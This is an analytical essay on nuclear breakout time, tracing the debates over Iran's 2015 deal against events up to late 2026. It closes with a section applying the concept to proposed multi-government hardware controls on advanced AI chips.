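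But governments had a reason to leave weaponization out of breakout time. Albright told the subcommittee that making the material is the only part of the work that outsiders can reliably discover and act against. Work on explosives, electronics and metal parts is notoriously hard to detect. The Carnegie Endowment adds that information about weaponization is so hard to get that lacking it does not even count as an intelligence gap. A state could also finish the non-nuclear parts before it began to enrich, at some risk of being noticed. So other governments cannot count on being able to use the extra months that weaponization takes.

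Thielmann and Wright accept the narrow measure for planning an attack, because an attack is most likely to succeed while the material is still at a known plant. Davenport and Masterson worry that people who believe a state must be stopped before it has enough material for one bomb may treat a short breakout time as a reason to attack. An attack would only delay Iran's program, and it might convince Iran's leaders that they needed a bomb. Both points are reasonable, since the end of breakout may be the last good moment to bomb an enrichment plant, but diplomacy could still work after that.

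One untested bomb is also a poor deterrent, and a test would use it up. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that Iran would need material for at least two bombs, and even three would leave a lot to chance. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist quoted in The Guardian's *A compromise proposal for nuclear talks with Iran* (2014), thought a stock of highly enriched uranium would invite an attack. He expected Iran to pretend for a long time that it had no bomb, even after building one.

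The time that extra bombs add depends on the stockpile. By Samore's figures, Iran had enough low-enriched uranium for about seven bombs just before the deal, so it could have produced the material for a second bomb about as quickly as for the first. In 2022 Samore estimated that the material for the first would take a few weeks and the material for the second a few months, because Iran would use up its most enriched uranium on the first.

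The one-bomb estimate is therefore best read as a minimum, because a deal that keeps a state a year away from one bomb keeps it further away from three. That makes the estimate a cautious figure for planning, but of little use for predicting when a sensible government would start a dash for a bomb.

### Capacity and intent

Every country has a breakout time, as Davenport and Masterson point out, and it measures what a state could do, whatever its leaders intend. Albright, who relied on breakout estimates more than almost anyone, noted that Japan also enriches uranium but doesn't attract the suspicion that Iran does. He thought the world would worry much less about Iran if the country had never worked on a nuclear weapon.

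Vaez adds that Iran had not dashed for a bomb, although by March 2015 its breakout time had been below six months for four years. American intelligence agencies also thought Iran's leaders were weighing costs and benefits rather than rushing to a weapon. They attributed Iran's 2003 decision to halt its weapons programme mainly to international pressure, according to the CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*. Vaez, like Davenport and Masterson, concludes that other governments should address both Iran's centrifuges and its reasons for wanting a bomb, the latter through talks on regional security and economic ties.

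The standard reply is that nobody can measure intentions. The Jerusalem Center's *Decoding the U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* calls intentions the least reliable part of intelligence, because judgements about them often reflect what the analyst already expects. Eisenstadt notes that American intelligence took nearly four years to learn of the 2003 halt, so it could also miss a decision to start. A leader can change his mind in a day, but installing thousands of centrifuges takes months, and inspectors can count them.

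The four years Vaez cites also prove less than he suggests. Iran did not dash for a bomb, but it faced sanctions, sabotage and the threat of air strikes throughout that time. Its restraint shows that a short breakout time is not enough to cause a dash, but the length of breakout time could still make a difference.

Capacity can also matter when a state's leaders have no plan to build a bomb. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes states that used their ability to make nuclear weapons as a source of influence. In 1977 a Yugoslav general boasted of his country's research and industrial capacity and warned that it would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Eisenstadt thought Iran might want similar influence, since countries that accepted it as a threshold state would act cautiously in any crisis for fear of provoking a breakout. A state with this aim wants a short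 breakout time for its own sake, so measuring its capacity captures something important about what it wants.

### One number at the bargaining table

In 2014 the talks were stuck on how many centrifuges Iran could keep, and critics who wanted a deal blamed this partly on the focus on breakout time. In *Iran Negotiations Cannot Be Based on "Breakout" Alone* (2014), Heeley, a defence analyst, and Gard, a retired American general, complained that people in Washington rarely judged a possible deal by anything else. They thought the United States could react in weeks if it drew up plans in advance, so demanding a full year of breakout time might wreck the talks for little gain.

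Thielmann and Wright thought that if the talks failed, Iran would probably cut back inspections, and a dash for a bomb might then go unnoticed. A breakout time of two months under close inspection could be safer than a longer one without it. They warned against giving up inspection rights for a few extra months of breakout time, which mattered less than Washington believed.

Acton proposed that the United States compromise on centrifuge numbers in exchange for more ways of finding secret plants. Inspectors could take environmental samples anywhere open to the public, which might pick up traces of leaked uranium. They could also track the non-nuclear materials needed to make uranium hexafluoride and interview Iranian scientists without government minders present. He thought Iran's negotiators had little freedom to compromise on centrifuges but might have more on inspection. Lewis went further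 and called limits on centrifuges "a fool's errand".

An article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute agreed that the one-year figure was a distraction, but it wanted a tougher deal. It quoted Samore as saying that the administration needed a one-year breakout time to sell the agreement to Congress and American allies. It argued that pursuing that figure led negotiators to neglect Fordow, centrifuge research and a full count of Iran's machines. Heinonen had suggested that Iran might have thousands of extra IR-2ms, or parts for them, outside its declared plants. The article favoured dismantling surplus centrifuges over storing them, and suggested that Iran might be more afraid to dash for a weapon if it expected prompt bombing than if it expected a year of diplomacy.

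So critics used the same complaint to argue both for leaving Iran with more centrifuges and for leaving it with fewer. Breakout time leaves out important things, but that alone doesn't determine how many centrifuges a deal should allow.

The Guardian answered Lewis well, arguing that if Iran had many centrifuges and a short breakout time, any interruption in monitoring could look like the start of a dash for a bomb. Some interruptions would have innocent causes, such as a quarrel over procedure. A dispute that kept inspectors out for two weeks would take up about 4% of a one-year breakout time, but nearly a quarter of a two-month one. A longer breakout time therefore makes inspection more useful, because governments have time to find out what went wrong before they act.

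Others had wanted both all along, including Colin Kahl, whose paper for CNAS, an American think-tank, asked for a longer breakout time, faster detection and assurances against secret sites. The negotiators largely got this combination. Eisenstadt judged that Iran would have a very hard time building secret plants for ten to fifteen years if it carried out the April 2015 framework as the Americans described it, but he doubted that Iran would do so. Heeley and Gard had feared that the one-year demand would sink the deal, but it did not. Iran might have accepted more inspection in exchange for more centrifuges, but there is no sign that anyone made the offer.

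### A red line measured in months

The Trump administration began to insist on the one-year figure in 2019, after the United States had left the deal. That May, Iran announced that it would stop observing some of the deal's limits, and John Bolton, the national security adviser, described any expansion of enrichment as a deliberate attempt to shorten breakout time. Brewer and Nephew (2019), in *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy*, took this as the start of a new American red line.

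They argued that Iran could not know when it was about to cross such a line, since even America's allies had not fully agreed on the assumptions during the talks. Iran would more likely judge the danger from experience. Before 2015 it had held far more enriched uranium without being attacked, and Israel's own red line had seemed to allow up to 200 kg enriched to nearly 20%. Iran might therefore cross the American line without believing it had risked war.

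The published estimates support them. A July 2019 JINSA study, as described by The Hill, put breakout time at 10 to 11 months, which would mean Iran was already over the line. Albright and Burkhard's estimate for a breakout using the stored IR-2m centrifuges would put Iran over the line from the day the deal took effect, even while it complied with all its limits.

Brewer and Nephew also doubted that the line could be enforced short of war. Washington had already imposed most of the sanctions it could threaten. If Iran crossed the line, the president would have to attack over a modest change in an estimate or do nothing. Doing nothing would weaken later threats over more serious Iranian steps. They thought the administration was guarding against the wrong event anyway, because Iran's most likely route to a weapon was a secret one.

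Brewer and Nephew accepted that a clear warning can be useful, and that taking a firm stand early may prevent a worse crisis later. A supporter of the red line might add that vagueness helps, because a cautious government will stay well back from a line if it doesn't know exactly where it is. Brewer and Nephew argued that Iran was unlikely to be so careful, because it had watched Trump make grand threats and fail to carry them out.

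A line based on an action is easier to recognise. Samore cites a report that the United States and Israel had informally agreed to treat enrichment to 90%, or work on a weapon, as the trigger for a tougher policy. Iran would know if it had started enriching to 90%, and inspectors would probably find out quickly. But a state with plenty of 60% enriched uranium crosses this line only weeks before it has enough material for a bomb. The deal's limits in kilograms and percentages are just as clear, and a state would cross them much earlier, but few people would support going to war because it had a few kilograms too much reactor fuel.

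### Closing the known route

Defenders of breakout time conceded much of this. In his 2015 Brookings article, Nephew wrote that Iran would have to be "mad" to risk an attack for the sake of one weapon. He agreed that a secret programme was the thing to fear most, but he still used breakout time to compare possible deals. Despite their criticism, Davenport and Masterson called a longer breakout time a critical benefit of the deal.

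Defenders' stronger argument was that if limits at known plants make an open dash hopeless, a state that wants a bomb has to build it in secret, which should take longer and carry more risk. Albright wanted a deal that would make every path to a bomb slow and risky.

A secret route is certainly slow. Samore says that a hidden enrichment plant would take Iran years to build. The limits on the known programme would slow it further by leaving little enriched uranium to start from. Suppose Iran had a hidden plant with 1,000 IR-2ms, each doing 4 SWU of work a year. By the figures Henderson used, the time it would need after the plant was ready would be:

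| Uranium available to the secret plant | Time to one significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 14 months |
| Natural uranium and the 300 kg that the deal allowed | 12 months |
| Plenty of 3.67% enriched uranium | 5 months |
| Plenty of nearly 20% enriched uranium | 6 weeks |

Iran would have to take the enriched uranium from inspected sites, and inspectors would probably notice within a week or two. Other countries would then have about a year to respond if the deal's stockpile limit held, but only about a month if Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20%. Natural uranium would also be hard to obtain unnoticed. Iran would need about five tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, and Eisenstadt thought that a large diversion from the declared programme would probably be detected, while a complete secret supply chain would be hard to hide.

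The limit on working centrifuges did less to slow a secret plant, which needs only a fraction of Iran's machines, than to make one easier to detect. Eisenstadt expected a secret programme to be harder to spot amid the activity of a large civilian one. But lengthening breakout time can also make secret work easier to hide. Kuperman had wanted Iran's stored IR-1s destroyed, which would have prevented Iran from reinstalling them in a dash for a bomb. Nephew objected that Iran would then demand a factory to make replacements, and that legal production on this scale would help hide illegal production.

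There is good evidence that Iran would risk discovery if it built a bomb in secret, but the evidence for states in general is poor. Outsiders discovered both Natanz and Fordow years before either plant began enriching uranium. Samore describes an Iranian nuclear establishment full of leaks: exiles published details of secret sites, German intelligence obtained documents from Iranian scientists, and saboteurs apparently had inside help. By Eisenstadt's account, American intelligence did much worse elsewhere. It learned about a Syrian reactor only when the reactor was nearly complete. It had long suspected that North Korea was enriching uranium, but found out about the centrifuge plant at Yongbyon only when North Korea showed it to visiting former US officials. South Africa built six bombs before confirming that it had a weapons programme. Any undiscovered plants are missing from this record,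 so the true detection rate must be lower than it appears.

Getting caught also hurt Iran less than the word "risky" suggests. Iran suffered sanctions and isolation, but it kept both Natanz and Fordow as declared plants after they were exposed. The 2015 deal then let it keep enriching at Natanz and keep centrifuges at Fordow.

There is little evidence that limits on known plants push a state toward secrecy, since Iran chose secrecy for both plants long before anyone imposed such limits. The claim fits Iran better after 2009, if Albright was right that Iran had come to prefer open expansion. Even if limits did push Iran toward a slower, secret route, other governments would not necessarily get more warning. If an open dash takes a year and inspectors notice it after two weeks, governments have 50 weeks to respond. If a secret effort takes five years and nobody finds it until the last three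 months, they have only those three months. Pushing a state onto the slower route therefore helps other governments only if inspectors or spies find the secret plant early.

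## The points in dispute tested against events from 2018 to 2026

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, less than two and a half years after Iran's limits took effect. Iran kept to the limits for about another year. Every quarterly IAEA report in the three and a half years from January 2016 confirmed its compliance, according to Responsible Statecraft (2020). Inspectors found the first breaches in July 2019, and over the next few years Iran exceeded the limits on centrifuges, uranium and enrichment levels.

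These events test several of the arguments about breakout time, though under conditions that few people considered in 2015. They don't test the arguments about the expiry of the limits, because by January 2026, when the first limits on enrichment capacity were due to lapse, Iran had long since abandoned them and American aircraft had bombed its enrichment plants.

### From a year to less than a week

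The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, collects most of the official American estimates. The Arms Control Association's *Constraining Iran's Nuclear Potential in the Absence of the JCPOA*, which Kelsey Davenport wrote in July 2024, adds one for early that year. Together with the 2019 estimate by JINSA, they give this series:

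| Date | Breakout time | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Under the deal | At least 12 months | US government |
| July 2019 | 10–11 months | JINSA |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week | State Department official |
| Early 2024 | About 1 week | Arms Control Association |
| May 2025 | Probably less than 1 week | US Defense Intelligence Agency |

Most of the fall in breakout time came between 2019 and 2022. Iran's first breaches only restarted work that the deal had stopped, such as enriching to 20%, and Davenport thinks Iran could have reversed them quickly. Its engineers then gained knowledge that no agreement can remove, when Iran began enriching to 60%, which it had not mastered before the deal, and ran advanced centrifuges on a large scale.

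Events favour the deal's defenders in the argument over what would happen without it. Blinken had warned in 2015 that Iran could return to 20% enrichment, let its stockpile grow and shut inspectors out. Iran did the first two and cut back inspection. Netanyahu had argued that more pressure would produce better terms. Trump tried more pressure from 2018, but by June 2025 there was no new agreement and Iran was about a week from producing enough material for a bomb.

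But the comparison has two weaknesses. First, Iran expanded its programme after the United States had abandoned an agreement that Iran was keeping, so Iran had a grievance and a reason to build leverage. It might have behaved differently if the talks had failed in 2015. Second, Washington did not keep up the pressure throughout. It paused some sanctions on Iranian oil exports under an informal understanding in 2023, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), an article in the Texas National Security Review.

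### More than three years without a dash

By March 2022, Iran could have produced enough material for a bomb in about a week. It remained that close until June 2025 but did not rush to produce it. In early 2025, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. One agency repeated the judgement on the day American aircraft struck Iran, finding no sign that Iran had decided to build a bomb, according to a June 2025 report by CBS News.

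Vaez had made a similar point in 2015, when Iran's breakout time had been below six months for four years. The later record is much stronger evidence, because the breakout time was far shorter and Iran had more reason to want a bomb. Israel attacked targets in Iran in April and October 2024 and crippled Hezbollah, Iran's most capable ally. In April 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security (2025) warned that Iran might launch a secret crash programme "at any moment". It rated the overall threat as extreme, and short breakout time contributed more points to that rating than any other factor. But Israel started the war that broke out two months later.

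Iran did use its short breakout time, much as Eisenstadt had expected. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* describes the sequence. In November 2023, just after the IAEA's board had decided not to censure it, Iran sped up its production of 60% enriched uranium. Early in 2024, the head of its atomic energy organization said the country had already achieved deterrence without a weapon. That April, after Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel, Iranian officials began to threaten openly to build a bomb if Israel attacked their nuclear sites.

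Iran's threats had some effect in Washington but little in Jerusalem. By autumn, Israel had destroyed Iran's best air defences, and Iranian officials had mostly stopped making the threats. The article suggests that they had come to see them as an invitation to attack. This is evidence against relying on a short breakout time as a substitute for a bomb.

Iran seems to have worked on building the weapon itself, which breakout time does not measure, rather than dashing to produce weapons-grade uranium. Around March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence noticed Iranian scientists doing computer modelling, explosives work and metallurgical research that could help with a weapon. By July, the American agencies had dropped their usual statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. Around the end of the year, Iran reportedly began to explore a cruder bomb that it could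 build faster.

Estimates of the time to a finished weapon reflect some of this. The later ones below come from officials who spoke to Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters in May 2026:

| Date | Time needed | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About 1 year | Material and weapon, made in parallel |
| April 2022 | About 1 year | Weapon work only |
| March 2023 | Several months | A weapon; assumptions not explained |
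| Before the June 2025 strikes | 3–6 months | Material and weapon |
| After the June 2025 strikes | 9–12 months | Material and weapon |
| May 2026 | 9–12 months | Material and weapon |

The 2015 figure complicates the case for the deal. If the weapon work took a year and could go on alongside enrichment, Iran was a year from a bomb whether its material took three months or twelve. By that estimate, the deal made enrichment, which inspectors can see, take as long as the weapon work, which is mostly hidden from them, without lengthening the total time. This helps anyone who needs evidence before acting, but it is not the benefit many people thought the deal offered.

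From 2022 to 2025 Iran's breakout time barely changed, while the estimated time to a finished weapon fell from about a year to a few months. Part of the drop may come from analysts counting a cruder device. Even so, the period supports Thielmann and Wright, who had wanted to measure the time to a usable bomb. Once a country needs only a week to produce enough material for a bomb, breakout time can hardly fall further, so it no longer shows whether the danger is growing. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* reports that American and Israeli officials agreed that Iran could break out rapidly but disagreed about its weapons work.

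So a short breakout time does not by itself cause a dash for a bomb, as the critics said, but it may still be dangerous. Iran faced two enemies ready to bomb it, and after a week of enrichment it would still have needed months to build a weapon under attack. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* finds signs that Iranian officials doubted they could finish a bomb quickly enough in a crisis. They may have held back because they expected to be caught before they finished, and nobody can know what they would have done in 2026 if Israel had not attacked.

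### The response came before any dash

Einhorn had expected governments to start with clarification and diplomacy, go on to the Security Council and sanctions, and use force last. The actual order was almost the reverse:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Inspectors confirm the first breaches of the deal's limits |
| March 2022 | A US official puts breakout time at as little as a week |
| April–June 2025 | The United States and Iran hold talks |
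| 12 June 2025 | The IAEA's board finds Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations |
| 13 June 2025 | Israel begins bombing; the United States joins just over a week later |
| September 2025 | UN sanctions return |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again, during another round of talks |
| 9 September 2026 | The IAEA's board reports Iran to the Security Council |

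The last step, reporting Iran to the Security Council, came almost fifteen months after the finding of non-compliance because it required a second resolution. Murphy (2026) adds in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that the Council was unlikely to do much even then, since Russia and China have vetoes. On this evidence, Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh were right that a year might be too short for this route.

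Britain, France and Germany started the deal's procedure for restoring the old UN sanctions at the end of August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later over Russian and Chinese objections. The procedure was as fast as the administration had promised, but the three governments started it six years after Iran's first breach and more than three years after breakout time had fallen to about a week. The United States had tried to restore the sanctions in 2020, but most of the Security Council said the country had lost that right by leaving the deal.

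In the earlier inequality, almost all of the delay came from deciding. Iran's short breakout time was one cause. In November 2023 and again in March 2024, the United States persuaded its European partners not to censure Iran at the IAEA, partly because it feared that Iran would respond by expanding its programme. As a state gets closer to a bomb, a mild response looks riskier to the governments considering it and they take longer to agree on one, so the two sides of the inequality are not independent. Brewer and Nephew had worried about a president who would have to choose between attacking and doing nothing. For several years the United States and its allies did almost nothing, and then Israel and the United States attacked.

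Iran's stockpile had been large for years before the bombing, so its size alone did not prompt the attack. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* calls Iran's growing weapons research a key factor in Israel's decision, and says the Israeli government tolerated much less risk after Hamas's attack of October 2023. Iran's defences were also weak by the time of the bombing. US officials gave little weight to whether Iran intended to build a weapon. When CBS News asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio whether Khamenei had ordered one, he called the issue "irrelevant", because Iran had everything it needed to build it. The White House press secretary said that Iran could make a bomb within weeks if it chose to, and that this made the threat imminent.

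Davenport and Masterson had feared that a short breakout time would become a reason to attack, and it did. Defenders of the one-year target can argue from the same events that a long breakout time protects the restricted state as well as its neighbours, because it removes the best argument for attacking first. If a state could produce the material for a bomb within a week of deciding to, a government determined to stop it could not safely wait for evidence of that decision, and would have to act on capacity and guess at intent. If production took a year, the government would have time to wait for evidence.

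The original case's central claim, that a long margin would leave time for diplomacy and sanctions to work, remains untested, though. Iran made no dash for a bomb, and the one-year margin had disappeared long before anyone needed it. The slow decisions after 2019 are discouraging, but an open dash might have prompted faster decisions than six years of gradual breaches did. The American withdrawal had also split the coalition that was supposed to respond.

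### What force achieved

An early American defence intelligence report found that the June 2025 strikes had set Iran back by only a few months (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, Associated Press, 2025). Later assessments judged the strikes somewhat more effective. Slattery and colleagues report that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known working enrichment plants, and that American agencies raised their estimate of the time Iran would need to build a bomb from 3–6 months to 9–12 months.

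The 2026 war had not lengthened that estimate by May, partly because the American attacks concentrated on conventional forces, leaders and military industry. It was also partly because the stockpile lay too deep for American bombs and few other major nuclear targets remained. The officials' account suggests that no attack will add much time unless it destroys or removes the uranium.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) gives a far larger effect, from roughly six months to as much as two and a half years for a crude device if Iran gets no foreign help. It calls this "breakout time", although the figure includes building the bomb. Albright also thought Israel's killing of nuclear scientists had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. Such estimates depend on how much the loss of particular people has set Iran back, which is harder for outsiders to judge than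 the number of centrifuges in a hall.

The majority estimate is that two wars delayed Iran's nuclear programme by about six months. Einhorn had correctly expected that air strikes would delay the programme only temporarily and that inspectors would lose access. He had also feared that Iran would then build a bomb as fast as it could, but there was no verified sign of that by November 2026.

### Estimating without inspectors

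Breakout time is the enrichment work still needed for one bomb divided by the rate at which a country's centrifuges can do it, and inspectors used to supply the data for both. They began to lose track of how many centrifuges Iran had in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring, as required by a law passed after the assassination of the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants but not the workshops that made centrifuges, and in 2023 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency could no longer be sure of accounting for all the centrifuges.

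In April 2024, after its missile attack on Israel, Iran closed its nuclear sites to inspectors for a day, probably because it feared an Israeli strike. That would make the closure the kind of innocent interruption that The Guardian had warned about ten years earlier. One day is less than 0.3% of a one-year breakout time, but it was a seventh of the week that Iran then needed. Nobody treated the closure as the start of a dash for a bomb, but Davenport pointed out that Iran could use such a crisis as a pretext for keeping inspectors out and get a few days' start before anyone noticed.

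The IAEA withdrew its inspectors in June 2025, during the first war. They have not returned to the bombed sites, and between February and November 2026 they inspected only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. In June 2026 the agency told its members that it could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, in what form or where, or whether Iran was still enriching. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) notes that the agency is supposed to check highly enriched uranium every month. By mid-November 2026 the agency had not done so for about seventeen months.

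Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a little over ten significant quantities. Slattery and colleagues report that the IAEA believed about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. According to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Isfahan held 265 to 287 kg, Fordow up to 80 kg and Natanz the rest. The two estimates for Isfahan differ by roughly 45 to 65 kg, which is enough for at least one bomb.

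Iran keeps most of this uranium as gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. CBS News reported that Iranian officials had talked of putting canisters in the boots of cars and leaving the cars in public car parks. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that the uranium was under rubble and that there was no plan to dig it out. American agencies reportedly think Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening, which the agencies watch constantly. Outsiders would therefore have a fair chance of seeing Iran retrieve that uranium, if it is still there.

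Once Iran had the cylinders, it would need very little equipment. By the standard formula, enriching 60% uranium into one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes about 60 SWU if the plant leaves waste at 20%. Starting from natural uranium takes nearly 5,000 SWU. In *Coming Up Short*, a post on the blog Strategic Simplicity, the analyst Matthew Sharp assumes that a cascade has about 170 centrifuges and that Iran's best centrifuges each provide about 6 SWU a year. At that rate, one cascade in an unknown building could do the work in about three weeks. Building the cascade and getting it to run properly would take longer, but nobody outside Iran can say whether one already exists.

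This makes a single breakout estimate for late 2026 almost meaningless. Breakout would take a few weeks if Iran has a working cascade and can reach its uranium, but many months if it has neither. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment, but she was relying on intelligence rather than inspection.

That autumn, the IAEA did not know the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether the plant held any nuclear material, according to Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept out?*. In its November report, the agency called the lack of information "a matter of proliferation concern" (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). The United States was offering up to $20 million for information about the programme.

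In the same week Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former adviser to the supreme leader, said that Iran might enrich to 90% for propulsion systems, though he did not announce a decision. The red line at 90% that Samore described depended on inspectors seeing Iran cross it. Without inspectors, Iran could enrich to 90% undetected, or its enemies could wrongly conclude that it had.

Thielmann and Wright had argued that a two-month breakout time under close inspection could be safer than a longer one without it. The United States has in effect tried the longer breakout time without close inspection. Its agencies think Iran is further from a bomb than it was in early June 2025, yet the United States went to war again eight months later and was considering further strikes in November 2026. This favours the view of Thielmann and Wright, and also that of Acton, who would have accepted more centrifuges in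 exchange for better inspection. Their case would be stronger if Iran had ended inspection for its own reasons, but it shut inspectors out after being bombed and says it will not readmit them to the damaged sites while the threat of attack remains.

### Breakout time in the 2026 talks

The 2015 negotiators aimed for a breakout time of a specific number of months. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service afterwards that breakout time had helped to structure the technical talks and been useful for "selling it politically". There is little sign that later negotiators have used it the same way. Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026) lists the subjects under negotiation in June as enrichment limits, the stockpile, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections.

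The memorandum that the two presidents signed on 17 June required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a sanctions waiver, according to Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Within days the two governments contradicted each other about inspections. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and then Trump said inspectors would return, while Iran's foreign ministry said it had not agreed to this. The ceasefire broke down on 8 July.

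Outside the talks, analysts still use breakout time to compare possible deals, and the results are sobering. Sharp examines a "zero-zero" deal, under which Iran would stop enriching for some years and give up all its enriched uranium and installed centrifuges. He assumes that it then breaks the deal, installs new machines month by month, enriches natural uranium to 3.67% until it has about 1,000 kg, and takes that to 90%. The last row of the table applies his method to a slower pace of installation:

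| Terms of the deal | Machines Iran adds after breaking it | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 limits, as in 2015 | 2 cascades of IR-1s a month | 9 months, or nearly 12 with time to rearrange the plant |
| 2015 limits, now | 6 cascades of advanced machines a month | 4–5 months |
| Zero-zero, now | 6 cascades of advanced machines a month | 6–7 months |
| Zero-zero, now | 2 cascades of advanced machines a month | 9–10 months |

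Sharp calls his model a cartoon, but others had reached similar conclusions. State Department officials had already said that a return to the old limits would give a breakout time of less than a year, and Davenport wrote in 2024 that no new agreement was likely to restore the full year. By Sharp's figures, a complete ban on enrichment would now give Iran a breakout time only about half as long as a deal allowing 5,060 centrifuges once did. Because a ban is the strictest possible limit, limits on enrichment alone cannot make up for what Iran has learned.

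The result depends heavily on how fast Iran could install centrifuges. Sharp assumes six cascades a month, based on Iran's performance in 2025, when it may have been drawing on machines it had already built. Israel and the United States have since damaged Iran's centrifuge factories. A zero-zero deal might secure a breakout time of a year or more if Iran has no machines in store and can build only a few, but even six months might be optimistic if it has thousands hidden away. In *Can Trump Get a New Nuclear Deal With Iran?* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Sharp and Nate Swanson therefore call for detailed new inspection procedures as well as a moratorium and removal of the stockpile.

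People who disagreed about the 2015 deal have moved closer together on verification. The Arms Control Association's *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks* argues that limits will have minimal value without effective verification. JINSA (2026), a longtime critic of the deal, complains that American diplomacy and bombing since 2015 have both focused too narrowly on known enrichment plants. Grossi said in June that Iran's promise not to build a weapon would need very strong verification because "intentions are not enough" (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). Former officials told Furlong that even with access, checking Iran's uranium after such a long gap would be slow work (*Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*).

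By late November the talks had stalled over the stockpile, and mediators were warning of renewed fighting (Webindia123, *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict*, 2026). Iran's security chief insisted that the enriched uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) described some chance of an agreement, with the uranium and inspectors' access as the main obstacles. Diluting the uranium inside Iran, the minimum under the June memorandum, would lengthen breakout time almost as much as shipping it out, but only inspectors could confirm that Iran had diluted all of it.

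## What breakout time would mean for AI compute under shared control

The Iran deal limited machines that could make either reactor fuel or bomb material. Some researchers want comparable limits on the chips that train and run the most advanced AI systems. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a non-proliferation regime that would let a country import advanced chips only if its AI regulation had been certified. Other proposals would build the limits into the chips, so that nobody could use a large stock of them in certain ways without several governments' consent. A government with the chips on its own soil might still get around such limits eventually, and the time it would need is the closest counterpart to breakout time.

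### Why chips, and why several governments

Computing power, or "compute", is attractive to control because AI developers need it and cannot easily hide it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes both points and reports that the compute used to train leading models had doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Very few companies can make the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

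A three-part study for ARIA, a British research funding agency, makes the case for consent by several governments. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), starts from the premise that governments may fear their rivals will build dangerous systems, but are reluctant to restrain their own developers without assurance that the others are doing the same. An outside inspector could give that assurance, but the major powers would struggle to find one they all trusted with their secrets. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose that hardware attached to the chips do the checking. If a single government wrote the rules for that hardware, the others would have to trust that government instead, so several governments would have to approve the rules.

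Countries that are behind in AI might have a further reason to want this. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the study, suggests that a veto would give them leverage to make the leading countries slow down or share their technology.

### Keys, licences and rules

In the proposed design, each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small second processor that monitors the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip. This processor could block any computation that broke the agreed rules, such as a training run above a certain size. It would accept new rules only if the required governments had digitally signed them. Each government would hold its own secret key, so none could forge another's signature.

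The rules would also expire, perhaps every three months. The chip would then stop working or fall back to a restricted mode unless the owner installed a newly signed version. Petrie and colleagues argue that expiry is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely, because an owner can block an order to stop but cannot fake a renewal without the keys.

Much depends on how many governments must sign each renewal. If all of them must, any one can shut down everyone's chips by refusing. If one signature is enough, the chips stop only when every government refuses. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring every government's signature to change the rules, but only a majority to extend the existing ones. They admit that with three parties, two could still combine to extort concessions from the third.

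Letting licences expire is also a slow way to stop the chips. If a host government renewed its licences yesterday and broke the agreement today, the others would have to wait three months for the licences to run out. Shorter licences would reduce this delay, but they would make more work for data centres and give everyone less time to settle a dispute before the chips stopped.

### What exists and what is only proposed

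*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 possible controls by how close they are to use. Governments could deploy several now, including export controls, inspections of data centres and rough monitoring of electricity use. Built-in off-switches and licences enforced by the chip still need research. The central idea of shared control is that a training run cannot start until several parties have signed. Ansari calls this idea "speculative". It has no prototype, and its designers have not decided what should happen when a party doesn't respond.

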